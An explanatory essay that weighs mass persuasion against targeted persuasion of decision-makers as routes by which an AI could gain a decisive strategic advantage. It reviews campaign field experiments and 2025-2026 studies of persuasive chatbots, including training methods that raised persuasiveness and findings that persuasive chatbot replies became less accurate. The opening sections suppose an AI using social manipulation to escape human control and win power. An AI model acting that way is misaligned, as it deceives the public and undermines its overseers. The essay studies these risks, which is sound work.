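# Persuading the public or persuading key decision-makers: which could bring an AI to power

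## Two routes to influence, and how persuasion is measured

Persuasion is one way an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or a small group of people using one, might gain power over everyone else. There are two broad routes. Mass persuasion means trying to shift the average opinion or behaviour of a large population, usually by a small amount per person. Targeted persuasion means trying to change the mind of a particular decision-maker, someone whose own choice can change what a government, company or other organisation does, such as a president, a general or the head of a firm that trains AI models. Would an AI seeking dominance need to influence millions of people slightly, or a few people decisively?

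The technical term for this kind of dominance is "decisive strategic advantage". The philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted a chapter to it in *Superintelligence* (2014), and an Effective Altruism Forum entry, *Decisive strategic advantage* (2023), defines it as enough strategic superiority for an agent to achieve complete world domination. Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the circumstances, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. By the same reasoning, a persuasive AI gains less if its rivals have equally persuasive AIs.

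Bostrom's next chapter deals with abilities that could produce such an advantage. Katja Grace's reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 8* (2014), lists six "superpowers": improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, win support and encourage the courses of action it wants. Winning support sounds like mass persuasion, while escaping control might require persuading only a few engineers. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so out-arguing a debating champion would not by itself come close to showing that a chatbot has one. An AI that fell short on manipulation might also make up the difference with hacking or money.

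The mass route is also a concern because it could be fast. Burtell and Woodside (2023) point out in *Artificial Influence* that ideas normally take time to spread from person to person. A system that talks to millions of people directly could shift opinion before political institutions had time to react.

### Why prediction matters

Suppose a town of 100,000 voters is deciding whether to build a tram line, and an AI wants it built. The AI can campaign for votes in a referendum, or it can try to persuade the mayor, who can sign the contract without a referendum.

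In the referendum, the AI doesn't need to know what any single voter will do. Suppose each voter's response to the campaign varies by about 30 points around the average for reasons nobody can trace, such as a bad night's sleep. If those reasons are independent of one another, the variation in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of voters, and with 100,000 voters it is about a tenth of a point. The mayor is only one person, so the full 30 points remain. Averaging would not remove the effect of something that moved every voter at once, such as a tram crash in the next town, because their responses would no longer be independent.

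Some of the uncertainty about the mayor may be impossible for any predictor to remove. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues this from chaos theory, the study of systems in which tiny uncertainties grow exponentially. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day much more than ten days ahead, but historical averages still give usable odds. Parts of the brain also behave chaotically, so an AI could not reliably find an opening that works by testing a thousand of them on a simulation of the mayor. Averages can also mislead, because in some chaotic systems the statistical pattern itself shifts unpredictably, as AI Impacts' companion page *Chaos in Humans* (2023) notes.

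This limits how precisely an AI could script a person's behaviour. It is a weaker argument against persuasion in general, because much human behaviour is easy to predict (the page on humans calls the strong claim of unpredictability "clearly false") and a persuader in conversation can listen and adjust. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* added that a capable AI asked for plans would produce ones that do not depend on predicting unpredictable things. For the mayor, such a plan might be to repeat a good argument over several months.

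### Measuring an effect

Suppose researchers want to measure how a pro-tram chatbot affects opinion. They pay 2,000 of the town's voters to take part and pick 1,000 at random to talk with the chatbot for ten minutes. The other 1,000, the control group, talk with an ordinary chatbot about gardening. Everyone then rates their support for the tram from 0 to 100. The first group averages 58 and the control group 50, so the effect is 8 percentage points. Strictly, a percentage point measures a difference between two percentages, but persuasion researchers also use the term for one point on a 0 to 100 scale, so an 8-point rise in average support does not mean that 8 in every 100 voters changed sides.

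The control group is needed because opinions can change without the chatbot. If both groups stood at 47 a week earlier and the council has since cut the planned fare, a before-and-after comparison would attribute 11 points to the chatbot, even though 3 of them came from the fare cut. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used this design. Participants rated a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and the control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral, non-political topic.

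Chance also affects the result, since a different random draw of voters would have given a slightly different answer. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated studies, 95% of such ranges would contain the true effect. For the tram study, it runs from roughly 5 to 11 points. When the interval excludes zero, researchers call the effect statistically significant, though even a small effect can be statistically significant. Many of the better studies are also preregistered, meaning that the researchers committed to an analysis plan beforehand so they could not search for the comparison that came out best.

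Because studies use different scales, researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. If tram ratings have a standard deviation of 32 points, an effect of 8 points is 0.25 SD. There is no fixed rate for converting from SD back to points. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested overt and covert persuasion about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. Overt persuasion is open about arguing for a position, while covert persuasion is what a chatbot slips into conversations about other things.

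| | Overt conversation | Eight weeks of covert persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.36 | 0.034 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Percentage points on a yes-or-no version | 21 | 1 |

The overt effect is about ten times the covert one on the first two measures and about twenty times on the third. The yes-or-no measure counts only people who switch between support and non-support, and it came from one survey question, while the others combined three. The estimate of one percentage point is also very uncertain, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7.

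Persuasion's effects fade, and persistence is the share of the immediate effect that remains at a later measurement. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) had a chatbot argue for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that US states charge their residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately, and about 5 points of that increase remained five weeks later, a persistence of roughly two-fifths. Measured on an average of three related questions, persistence was closer to three-fifths. About a third of the participants did not complete the follow-up, so both figures rely on those who did.

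The tram study, like most research on AI persuasion, is a survey experiment, in which researchers recruit people, usually pay them, assign them a message or conversation and question them afterwards. A field experiment randomly assigns an intervention in the setting where it would normally occur. Effects can differ greatly between the two. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a campaign video's effect in a survey experiment would survive if it ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median guess was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. These are opinions, and about video rather than chatbots, but a sixty-fold spread among specialists suggests that real-world effects are hard to predict from survey results.

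### Receiving and accepting

The political scientist John Zaller provided a standard account of why effects shrink outside the survey. In *Information, Values, and Opinion*, Zaller (1991) took from earlier research a model in which opinion changes in two steps: a person receives a political message, then accepts or rejects it. He built a general theory on this model in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). The teaching handout *John Zaller's RAS Model* defines receiving a message as being exposed to it and comprehending it. A leaflet can therefore fail because a voter throws it away unread, or because the voter reads it and rejects its message.

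In a survey experiment nearly everyone receives the message, because the researchers pay them to. Outside it, a rough formula applies:

effect on the population ≈ reach × average effect on those reached

Reach is the share of the intended audience that receives and attends to the message. Suppose the tram campaign invites a random half of the town, 50,000 voters, to talk with its chatbot, and 2% of them do. If those 1,000 people move by 8 points each, the average over all 50,000 is 0.16 points. This average over everyone assigned to an intervention, including those it never reached, is the intent-to-treat effect. With a persistence of one half, 0.08 points remain on polling day. Effects this small are hard to detect. Even if researchers surveyed all 100,000 voters, the confidence interval around the 0.16 would extend about 0.4 points either way, unless they adjusted for each voter's earlier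 views.

Real take-up can be lower than 2%. When Chen and colleagues ran advertisements on Meta's platforms offering people $1 to talk with a political chatbot, 8,253 users saw them and 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. They estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would yield about 57,000 votes, or about four for every 10,000 people who saw it, if take-up stayed the same and the conversations had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points on each person who took part.

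Researchers also use the formula in reverse to estimate the effect per person reached. In the covert experiment by Velez and colleagues, the intent-to-treat effect was 0.034 SD, and assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who heard it argue its side by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.068 SD per person reached. This estimate is valid only if assignment changed opinions solely by getting people to hear the chatbot's argument, and if it kept no one from hearing the argument who otherwise would have. Even then, the estimate is under a fifth of the overt effect, so low reach explains part of the gap between the covert and overt effects, and a weaker message must explain much of the rest.

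Reach and effect are connected in this formula, so it is risky to take them from different studies. In Zaller's model, people who follow an issue closely are more likely to receive messages about it. People also resist arguments that conflict with their leanings, but only to the extent that they know enough to notice the conflict. The people who are easiest to reach are therefore often the best able to resist persuasion. The 1,000 voters who accept an invitation to discuss trams probably have views about trams already, and may not move by the 8 points that paid volunteers did.

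For the mayor, the same two steps are probabilities. If the AI has a 10% chance of getting a proper hearing and, given one, a 20% chance of changing the mayor's decision, its chance of getting the tram this way is 2%. These numbers are invented, and real ones would be very hard to obtain because no one can observe the same mayor both with and without the message. Researchers can randomise across hundreds of officials, but that gives an average effect, which may not apply to this mayor.

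### Attitudes, behaviour and outcomes

Persuading people to support a tram line could change how they rate it (an attitude), lead them to sign a petition, give money or vote (a behaviour), or result in a line that would not otherwise have been built (an outcome). Most experiments on AI persuasion measure attitudes, in the hope that changes in behaviour and outcomes will follow.

Changing people's attitudes may not change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models urge people in the UK to sign real petitions, and in the second of two experiments the signing rate was 19.7 percentage points higher than in the control group. But the versions of the chatbot that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in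 the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, close to zero. In the second, supplying facts about the issue was the best of eight strategies at changing attitudes and the worst at producing signatures. The attitude effects were concentrated among people who had not supported the cause, and the behavioural effects among people who already did. Eight or 15 data points are a weak test of correlation, and the eight strategies differed little in how many signatures they produced, so the experiments could have missed a modest link. Still, measured changes in attitudes are a poor basis for predicting what people will do, and signing a petition is far easier than most of the actions that would matter in a struggle for power.

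Elections show a similar gap. Zaller's *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012) discusses the political scientist Gabriel Lenz's finding that American partisans adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when choosing candidates.

A change in behaviour usually has to pass a threshold before it changes the outcome. If the tram campaign converts 100 No voters, the margin moves by 200 votes. That decides the referendum if the tram was going to lose by 150, but not if it was going to lose by 10,000. The mayor's behaviour is much closer to the outcome because one signature commits the town, although a court might void the contract or a successor might cancel it. A decisive strategic advantage would require outcomes that nobody else could reverse, and it is disputed whether either kind of persuasion could get an AI that far.

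The two routes can also affect each other. Zaller considers the evidence that political leaders shape public opinion stronger than ever, so an AI that won over a popular mayor might also win over part of the town. Leaders, in turn, are influenced by how they expect voters to react. In 1963, President Kennedy believed that voters would throw him out if South Vietnam fell to communism, and he acted on that belief even though polls at the time didn't show such strong feeling. A mayor the AI has entirely convinced may likewise refuse to sign for fear of what voters would do.

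## Political campaigns: what field experiments found

American election campaigns are a good source of evidence on mass persuasion. They have money, experienced staff and a clear goal, and some have let researchers choose at random which voters to contact.

Scholars have long suspected that campaigns change few minds. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and colleagues followed voters through the presidential elections of the 1940s and saw few of them switch sides. This "minimal effects" view was influential until newer research seemed to overturn it, but much of that research relied on surveys, party primaries or messages tested months before a vote. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) used 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of campaign contact's effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections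 is zero.

### Forty-nine field experiments

Forty of the experiments already existed, and they covered mail, phone calls, doorstep canvassing, leaflets, television and online advertisements. A few were natural experiments, without deliberate randomisation. When campaigns contacted voters in the last two months before a general election, support for their candidate rose by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). That is about one extra supporter for every 800 people contacted, or one in 175 at the most optimistic.

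Neither low reach nor inaccurate survey answers can explain an estimate this small. Wherever possible, Kalla and Broockman used the effect on people the campaign had reached. In experiments that randomised whole precincts and counted real votes, the average effect was −0.02 points.

The older studies gave only imprecise estimates for face-to-face conversation, which is where one would expect the largest effects. Kalla and Broockman therefore ran nine new studies with Working America, a labour-affiliated organisation that canvasses door to door. Seven were randomised experiments, which worked like this:

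1. Working America invited voters by mail to take paid online surveys on dozens of subjects, so that they would not connect the surveys with the canvassers who came later.
2. Canvassers visited the people who had enrolled. Chance determined whether a household got a political conversation or a placebo one, and the two scripts differed only after the canvasser had identified the voter.
3. Everyone who had come to the door, in either group, received an invitation to follow-up surveys. Leaving out the unanswered doors made the estimates much more precise, and it kept the two groups comparable.
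4. The researchers combined questions about vote choice and candidate ratings into one score and compared the groups.

In the political conversation, the canvasser asked which issue mattered most to the voter and then went through the candidates' records on it.

Four of the experiments measured support close to the 2016 election. Their pooled effect was −0.005 SD, roughly a quarter of a percentage point in the wrong direction, with an interval from about −2.2 to 1.7 points. Adding the older studies of personal contact and two non-randomized comparisons from 2016 gives an average of 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66. The best guess is roughly zero, but the data on personal contact don't rule out an effect large enough to be valuable to any campaign.

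### Where contact did change votes

The same canvassers could persuade people in other circumstances. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, they raised support for their candidate by about 11 points. The estimate for the final week was still 9 points, but it was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

Kalla and Broockman think party labels explain the difference. In a general election, voters who know only the candidates' parties can usually make the same choice they would make after studying both candidates. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, and a ballot measure has no party label. In the earlier experiments, campaigning moved votes on ballot measures by an average of 3.2 points (interval 1.4 to 5.0). The average for primaries was 4.5 points, but it rests on fewer studies and its interval runs from −1.4 to 10.4. An AI campaigning in the tram referendum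 would therefore have an easier job than one trying to elect a president.

Contact also worked when it came early, but the effect faded before election day. Four campaigns allowed a comparison over time (effects in percentage points):

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
| Television, Texas governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
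| Canvassing, Ohio Senate seat | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Canvassing, Washington state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | not measured |

All four early effects were statistically significant, and none of the later ones were. Each later estimate has a margin of error of several points, so the pattern is more convincing than any single row. Early effects are not guaranteed. Across all the older experiments that contacted voters early and measured the result immediately, the average effect was 2.1 points, with a confidence interval that just includes zero. The average is clearly positive only if one large study is excluded.

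One possible reason the same visit works in August and fails in October is that by October the news has already given voters as many arguments from both sides as they care to absorb. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *Voters can be persuaded to switch candidate support with new info*, found some support for this in survey experiments during the 2020 presidential race. They tested 291 messages on more than 113,000 people and found that information changed people's views more when it was about candidates they knew less about. If voters are hard to persuade partly because they have already heard the arguments, a persuader with new information could do better than the average campaign.

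A few campaigns did change votes late in a general election, after unusual efforts to find persuadable people. In Oregon in 2008, an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and wrote only to those who shared its view, telling them that the Republican senator was not consistently on their side. This moved their vote by 3.9 points. In North Carolina in 2016, Working America left leaflets blaming the Republican governor for the cost of a law on which toilets transgender people could use. An experiment showed that the leaflets won over black voters and put off white ones. The organisation had not foreseen this, and it took many white voters off its lists.

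In *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017), Kalla and Broockman estimate that this kind of experiment-guided targeting gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting by polls and intuition in one state's presidential race. But the evidence that the revised targeting worked comes from comparisons without random assignment, and they caution that the successes could be statistical flukes.

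### Testing advertisements

A small average effect could hide large effects that offset one another, as when an attack advertisement wins over independents but annoys everyone else. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) looked for such differences in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*. Over 29 weeks of the 2016 presidential campaign, they ran 59 survey experiments on 34,000 people, who had to watch the advertisements they were shown. The experiments used 49 real political advertisements and, for the control group, one for car insurance. On average, a political advertisement moved ratings of a candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote intention by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

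The effects didn't vary much either. After allowing for chance, Coppock and colleagues put the standard deviation between experiments at 0.07 scale points for ratings and 2 percentage points for votes. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and it made little difference whether a candidate or an outside group paid for the advertisement, or whether the viewer lived in a battleground state. Independents were no easier to persuade than partisans. The clearest exception was that Democrats responded more to pro-Democratic advertisements than to pro-Republican ones, while Republicans showed no such preference.

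Still, a standard deviation of 2 points is large relative to an average effect of 0.7. A campaign that could reliably pick advertisements one standard deviation better than average would get almost four times the average effect. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* analysed every test that 51 campaigns had run on one commercial platform, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. It found small but meaningful differences between advertisements, and common theories of persuasion were of limited help in predicting which would work best. So campaigns have to test, and an AI that could write and test thousands of messages might have an advantage.

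Results like these may not hold outside surveys. During the 2024 election, a public information campaign tried to raise conservative Texans' trust in elections, using messages similar to ones that had produced large gains in survey experiments. Thad Kousser and colleagues analysed the campaign as a field experiment and found no increase in general confidence, according to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*.

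Field experiments have the opposite weakness, in that many of them test only a tiny dose of campaigning. One pollster compared them to feeding someone a single potato chip and then checking whether their health had changed. Two experiments in the 2020 presidential election tested much larger doses.

*A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied an $8.9 million online campaign against Donald Trump by Acronym, a left-leaning group. Over eight months, Acronym showed each targeted voter an average of 754 advertisements and left a randomly chosen control group off its list. Voting records showed no change in average turnout (−0.06 percentage points, interval −0.30 to 0.17). Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people leaning towards Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those leaning towards Trump. The article's published errata give a cost of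 $4.46 per targeted voter, or roughly $1,100 for each additional Biden-leaning voter. Voting records don't show whom people voted for, so the experiment would have missed anyone who switched candidates.

The finding of no average effect also depends on the statistical method. In *A Comment on 'A 2 Million-Person, Campaign-Wide Field Experiment'*, Geissler, Maarouf and colleagues (2025) reproduced the original results, but they found a larger and statistically significant effect on average turnout when they applied a different method to the same data.

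In *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, to remove all political advertisements from randomly chosen users' feeds for the six weeks before the election. The average Facebook user in the control group saw 132 political advertisements in that time. Removing them had no detectable effect on turnout, candidate ratings, political knowledge, polarisation or votes. The study is limited as a test of persuasion because the advertisements went mostly to each party's own supporters. Nearly half of the presidential advertisements asked for donations, and only about a quarter tried to persuade.

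The finding of "no detectable effect" on votes is less conclusive than it sounds. Allcott and colleagues counted net votes, so a switch from Trump to Biden adds two and a vote for Biden by someone who would have stayed at home adds one. They estimated that the Facebook advertisements gained a party 2.0 net votes for every 100 of its own supporters, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.2. Facebook advertisements cost so little that even an effect well within that range would have been worth the money to the campaigns.

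*The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* reports an experiment from the same research project, in which people who left Facebook or Instagram entirely for six weeks barely changed their political attitudes either. Leaving Facebook may have slightly reduced votes for Trump, but the estimate did not meet the researchers' preregistered standard.

### Evidence that persuasion can work

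The best-known counterexample is Broockman and Kalla's own study of deep canvassing, a long, non-judgmental doorstep conversation in which the canvasser mostly asks questions and listens. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), they studied conversations of about ten minutes with voters in the Miami area. The canvassers asked people to recall a time when others had judged them for being different, and to consider whether transgender people might feel the same. Prejudice fell and was still lower three months later.

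In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), the same two researchers tested which part of the conversation mattered. Arguments alone had no effect on views about immigration. When the same conversations also included an exchange of personal stories, those views changed for at least four months, though only by about 0.08 standard deviations.

The deep canvassing results are compatible with a near-zero effect on candidate choice because the conversations were about a group of people, with no party label attached and no presidential campaign pulling voters back to their usual side. These conversations are also expensive, since each one takes a trained person's time. Chatbots would remove most of that cost, and in survey experiments they have generally moved opinions more than advertisements have.

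There is also contrary evidence about television advertising. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) compared neighbouring counties in different television markets, which saw different amounts of advertising in the 2004, 2008 and 2012 presidential elections. When one party's advertising lead was one standard deviation larger, its lead in votes was about half a percentage point larger. Allcott and colleagues cite a cost of $170 per vote from that study.

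Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, extended this kind of analysis to lower offices and to every election cycle from 2000 to 2018. Advertising had a considerably larger effect in races for the House or for state attorney general than in presidential races, as one would expect if voters respond to information about candidates they have barely heard of. Even so, Vavreck told The New Republic in *Do Political Ads Even Work* that "there are no game-changers". No single advertisement has a measurable effect on an election, and the effect of advertising depends on how many advertisements a campaign can run.

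Partisan news channels expose people to far more political content than any advertisement does. Fox News, a conservative channel, reached about a fifth of American towns between 1996 and 2000, for reasons that seem to have had little to do with local politics. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), the economists DellaVigna and Kaplan compared those towns with others and estimated that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. Towns did not get the channel at random, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment. But the study covers years of regular, voluntary viewing, which no field experiment on campaign contact has reproduced.

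These findings conflict less with Kalla and Broockman's than they might seem to. Half a point is a small effect, and Kalla and Broockman had little data on television, let alone on years of one-sided news. An average over everyone can also hide effects on a particular group. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) criticizes earlier research on social media for often reporting only averages. However, Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, argue that even the published effects are probably too high for real elections, because many studies isolate one message from the surrounding noise or take place when party loyalties are dormant.

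### Can small effects change who wins?

Even a small average effect can decide a very close election. George W. Bush won Florida in 2000, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. If a campaign had contacted 600,000 Floridians and converted one in 800, which is Kalla and Broockman's best guess for contact close to a general election, it would have won over 750 people. If each of them had switched from one candidate to the other, the margin would have moved by 1,500 votes. The same effort would have changed the result in almost no other state that year, and nobody knew beforehand that Florida would be so close. An actor who relied on effects this small would need luck or a way to campaign in many places at once.

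When both sides campaign, the votes they gain can cancel out, which affects who wins. Taken at face value, Allcott and colleagues' estimates imply that Facebook advertisements gained Biden 2.3 net votes per 100 Democratic users and Trump 1.3 per 100 Republican users. Since 60% of the users were Democrats, the combined result would be a gain for Biden of about 0.9 net votes per 100 users. Cancelling was also the traditional explanation for minimal effects, but it can't be why Kalla and Broockman found so little, because an opponent who didn't know which voters were in the treatment group could not respond only to them.

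A persuader with no effective opposition would keep all the support it gained. It might also gain more, because the early contacts that worked reached voters before the opposing arguments did. Most of these experiments took place in competitive elections, so they provide little evidence about a campaign that only one side can run.

Some effects are also too small for an ordinary experiment to detect. In an evenly divided electorate, a study would need about 2.5 million people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting one conversion per 800 people. Adjusting for party and earlier answers would greatly reduce that number, but the study would still need far more people than the usual survey includes. Failing to find an effect of this size is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

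Coppock and colleagues raise the possibility that many tiny effects add up to a big one, since each of their experiments measured one extra advertisement in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands. The effects can't simply be summed, though, and later advertisements probably add much less than the first few. The average Facebook user in Allcott and colleagues' control group saw about 55 more presidential advertisements for their own party than for the other. At 0.7 points each, those would have moved the vote by 38 points, but the estimate of 2 net votes per 100 people is equivalent to about 1 point. People scroll past advertisements on Facebook, and many of these asked for money, but that is unlikely to account for the whole gap.

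A campaign can also win by getting its existing supporters to vote, without changing anyone's preference. Working America's canvassers raised turnout in North Carolina by nearly 2 percentage points in 2016, and Kalla and Broockman estimate that canvassers would have produced more net votes by working on turnout than on persuasion. But turnout work can't add any more votes once all the supporters have voted.

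Kalla and Broockman suggest that a party could measure the effect of a whole campaign by choosing at random which legislative districts to target, or which strategy to use in each. This would capture the cumulative effect of many contacts and of any response by opponents.

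## The 2025 experiments on conversations with chatbots

Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that talking with a chatbot weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. Two larger projects, published in *Science* and *Nature* in December 2025, tested similar conversations about public policy and elections.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

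*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports three experiments in which 19 large language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) argued with people in the UK about 707 political issues. The experiments produced 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once.

Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements about one issue, and explained their view in writing. They then chatted with a model instructed to argue for a set position, and rated the statements again. They could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

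Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, ratings moved by 9.4 percentage points on average, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot. The advertisements that Coppock and colleagues tested moved ratings of presidential candidates by the equivalent of about one point on this scale, though people probably hold firmer views on candidates than on most of the 707 issues.

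The back-and-forth accounts for part of the effect. A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people 3.6 points more. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interaction over a generic message, but its studies were smaller.

Hackenburg and colleagues wanted to know which features of a chatbot matter most, so they varied them separately:

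| What they varied | Comparison | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | Ten times the computing power in initial training | 1.6 |
| The developer's further training | GPT-4o of March 2025 against GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Further training for persuasion | Open models with and without a system for picking the best reply | 2.3 |
| Prompt | "Use facts and evidence" against "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
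| Personalisation | With and without information about the participant | 0.4 |

The effect of size is hard to isolate, because larger models usually also get more and better further training (the stage that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant). The researchers therefore gave the same conversational training to a set of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Among these, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.8 points. Among commercial models, each trained further by its own developer, there was no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both probably much larger. If the overall trend continued, a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only about 3.2 points, less than the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o.

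The researchers tried two ways of training chatbots to persuade. First, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, but this produced no significant gain. They also used about 56,000 conversations to train a separate model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the predictor chose one. This raised a small Llama model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched the August 2024 GPT-4o. The headline finding that training can increase persuasiveness by as much as 51% probably comes from this result. The same method added only 0.6 points to commercial models, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

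So a persuader doesn't need the largest model. A group with modest resources could train a small one for persuasion without any AI company's permission, which makes it less likely that only one actor would have persuasive AI.

The researchers prompted the model to use one of eight strategies in each conversation. Telling it to supply facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, 27% more than simply telling it to be persuasive. Storytelling and other techniques from psychology did less well, and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction. This doesn't contradict the doorstep results, because a chatbot may be bad at deep canvassing, or people may not care whether a machine listens to them.

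Personalisation helped reliably but only slightly, adding 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5. In the simplest version, the model saw the participant's initial rating and written explanation. In the more elaborate versions, the researchers also used nine facts such as age, party and trust in AI when training the models or choosing replies. No version added more than a point. Hackenburg and colleagues see this as support for theories that different people respond to the same message in much the same way. However, the chatbots without this information could still adapt to what the participant typed, so the comparison measures the benefit of having information about the participant beforehand. None of the versions used anything like a detailed personal history.

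Finally, the researchers estimated that a chatbot with the best combination of model, training, prompt and personalisation would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed.

### More claims, less accuracy

Most of the successful changes made the chatbot state more facts, or things that looked like facts. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The most persuasive combination made 22.5 claims per conversation, against an average of 5.6. At 0.3 points each, the extra claims would account for about 5 of the 6.5 points it gained. The researchers randomised the prompts rather than the number of claims, so something else about the fact-heavy prompts could be responsible. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues later traced chatbots' advantage over skilled human persuaders to the number of claims they made.

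Another AI model checked 466,769 of the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It judged 81% of claims to be more accurate than not. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose:

- The newer GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to use facts, and in 78% under other prompts.
- Its claims were accurate about 13 percentage points less often than those of the older, less persuasive GPT-4o.
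- In the most persuasive combination, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

David Rand, a senior author of both the *Science* and the *Nature* study, suspects that a chatbot pressed for more and more facts eventually runs out of true ones and starts inventing them, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," he told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The *Science* data fit this view, since inaccurate claims brought no extra persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The researchers also told one model to make things up, and it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, though, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points.

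Falsehoods probably matter more when the facts are all on the other side. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could raise belief as well as lower it, but they became far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when the researchers told them to use only accurate information. On most political questions, such as whether to build a tram line, an honest advocate can find plenty of true facts for either side, so a rule against lying would hinder them much less.

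### Elections in three countries

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change people's preferences between candidates. Kalla and Broockman had found that campaign contact had almost no effect on such choices. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans rated their preference from 0 (strongly for Kamala Harris) to 100 (strongly for Donald Trump) and wrote about the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them. Each then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates, using what the participant had written and, where useful, a web search. The researchers ran similar experiments in Canada in the week before its April 2025 election, and in Poland in the two weeks before the first round of its presidential election that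 May.

The results below show the difference between people who talked with one candidate's chatbot and people who talked with the other's. For Canada and Poland, they cover only the standard version of the chatbot.

| Election | Shift in candidate preference (0–100 scale) | 95% confidence interval | Rise in intention to vote for each candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.9 | 2.0 to 3.7 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
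| Canada | 10.0 | 7.5 to 12.6 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland | 9.9 | 6.7 to 13.2 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

These figures are not directly comparable with those from the *Science* study, because they measure the gap between two opposing chatbots rather than a difference from a neutral control group. If the two chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved the average American by about 1.4 points and the average Canadian by 5. People who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved more. Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, told Science in Poland that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris.

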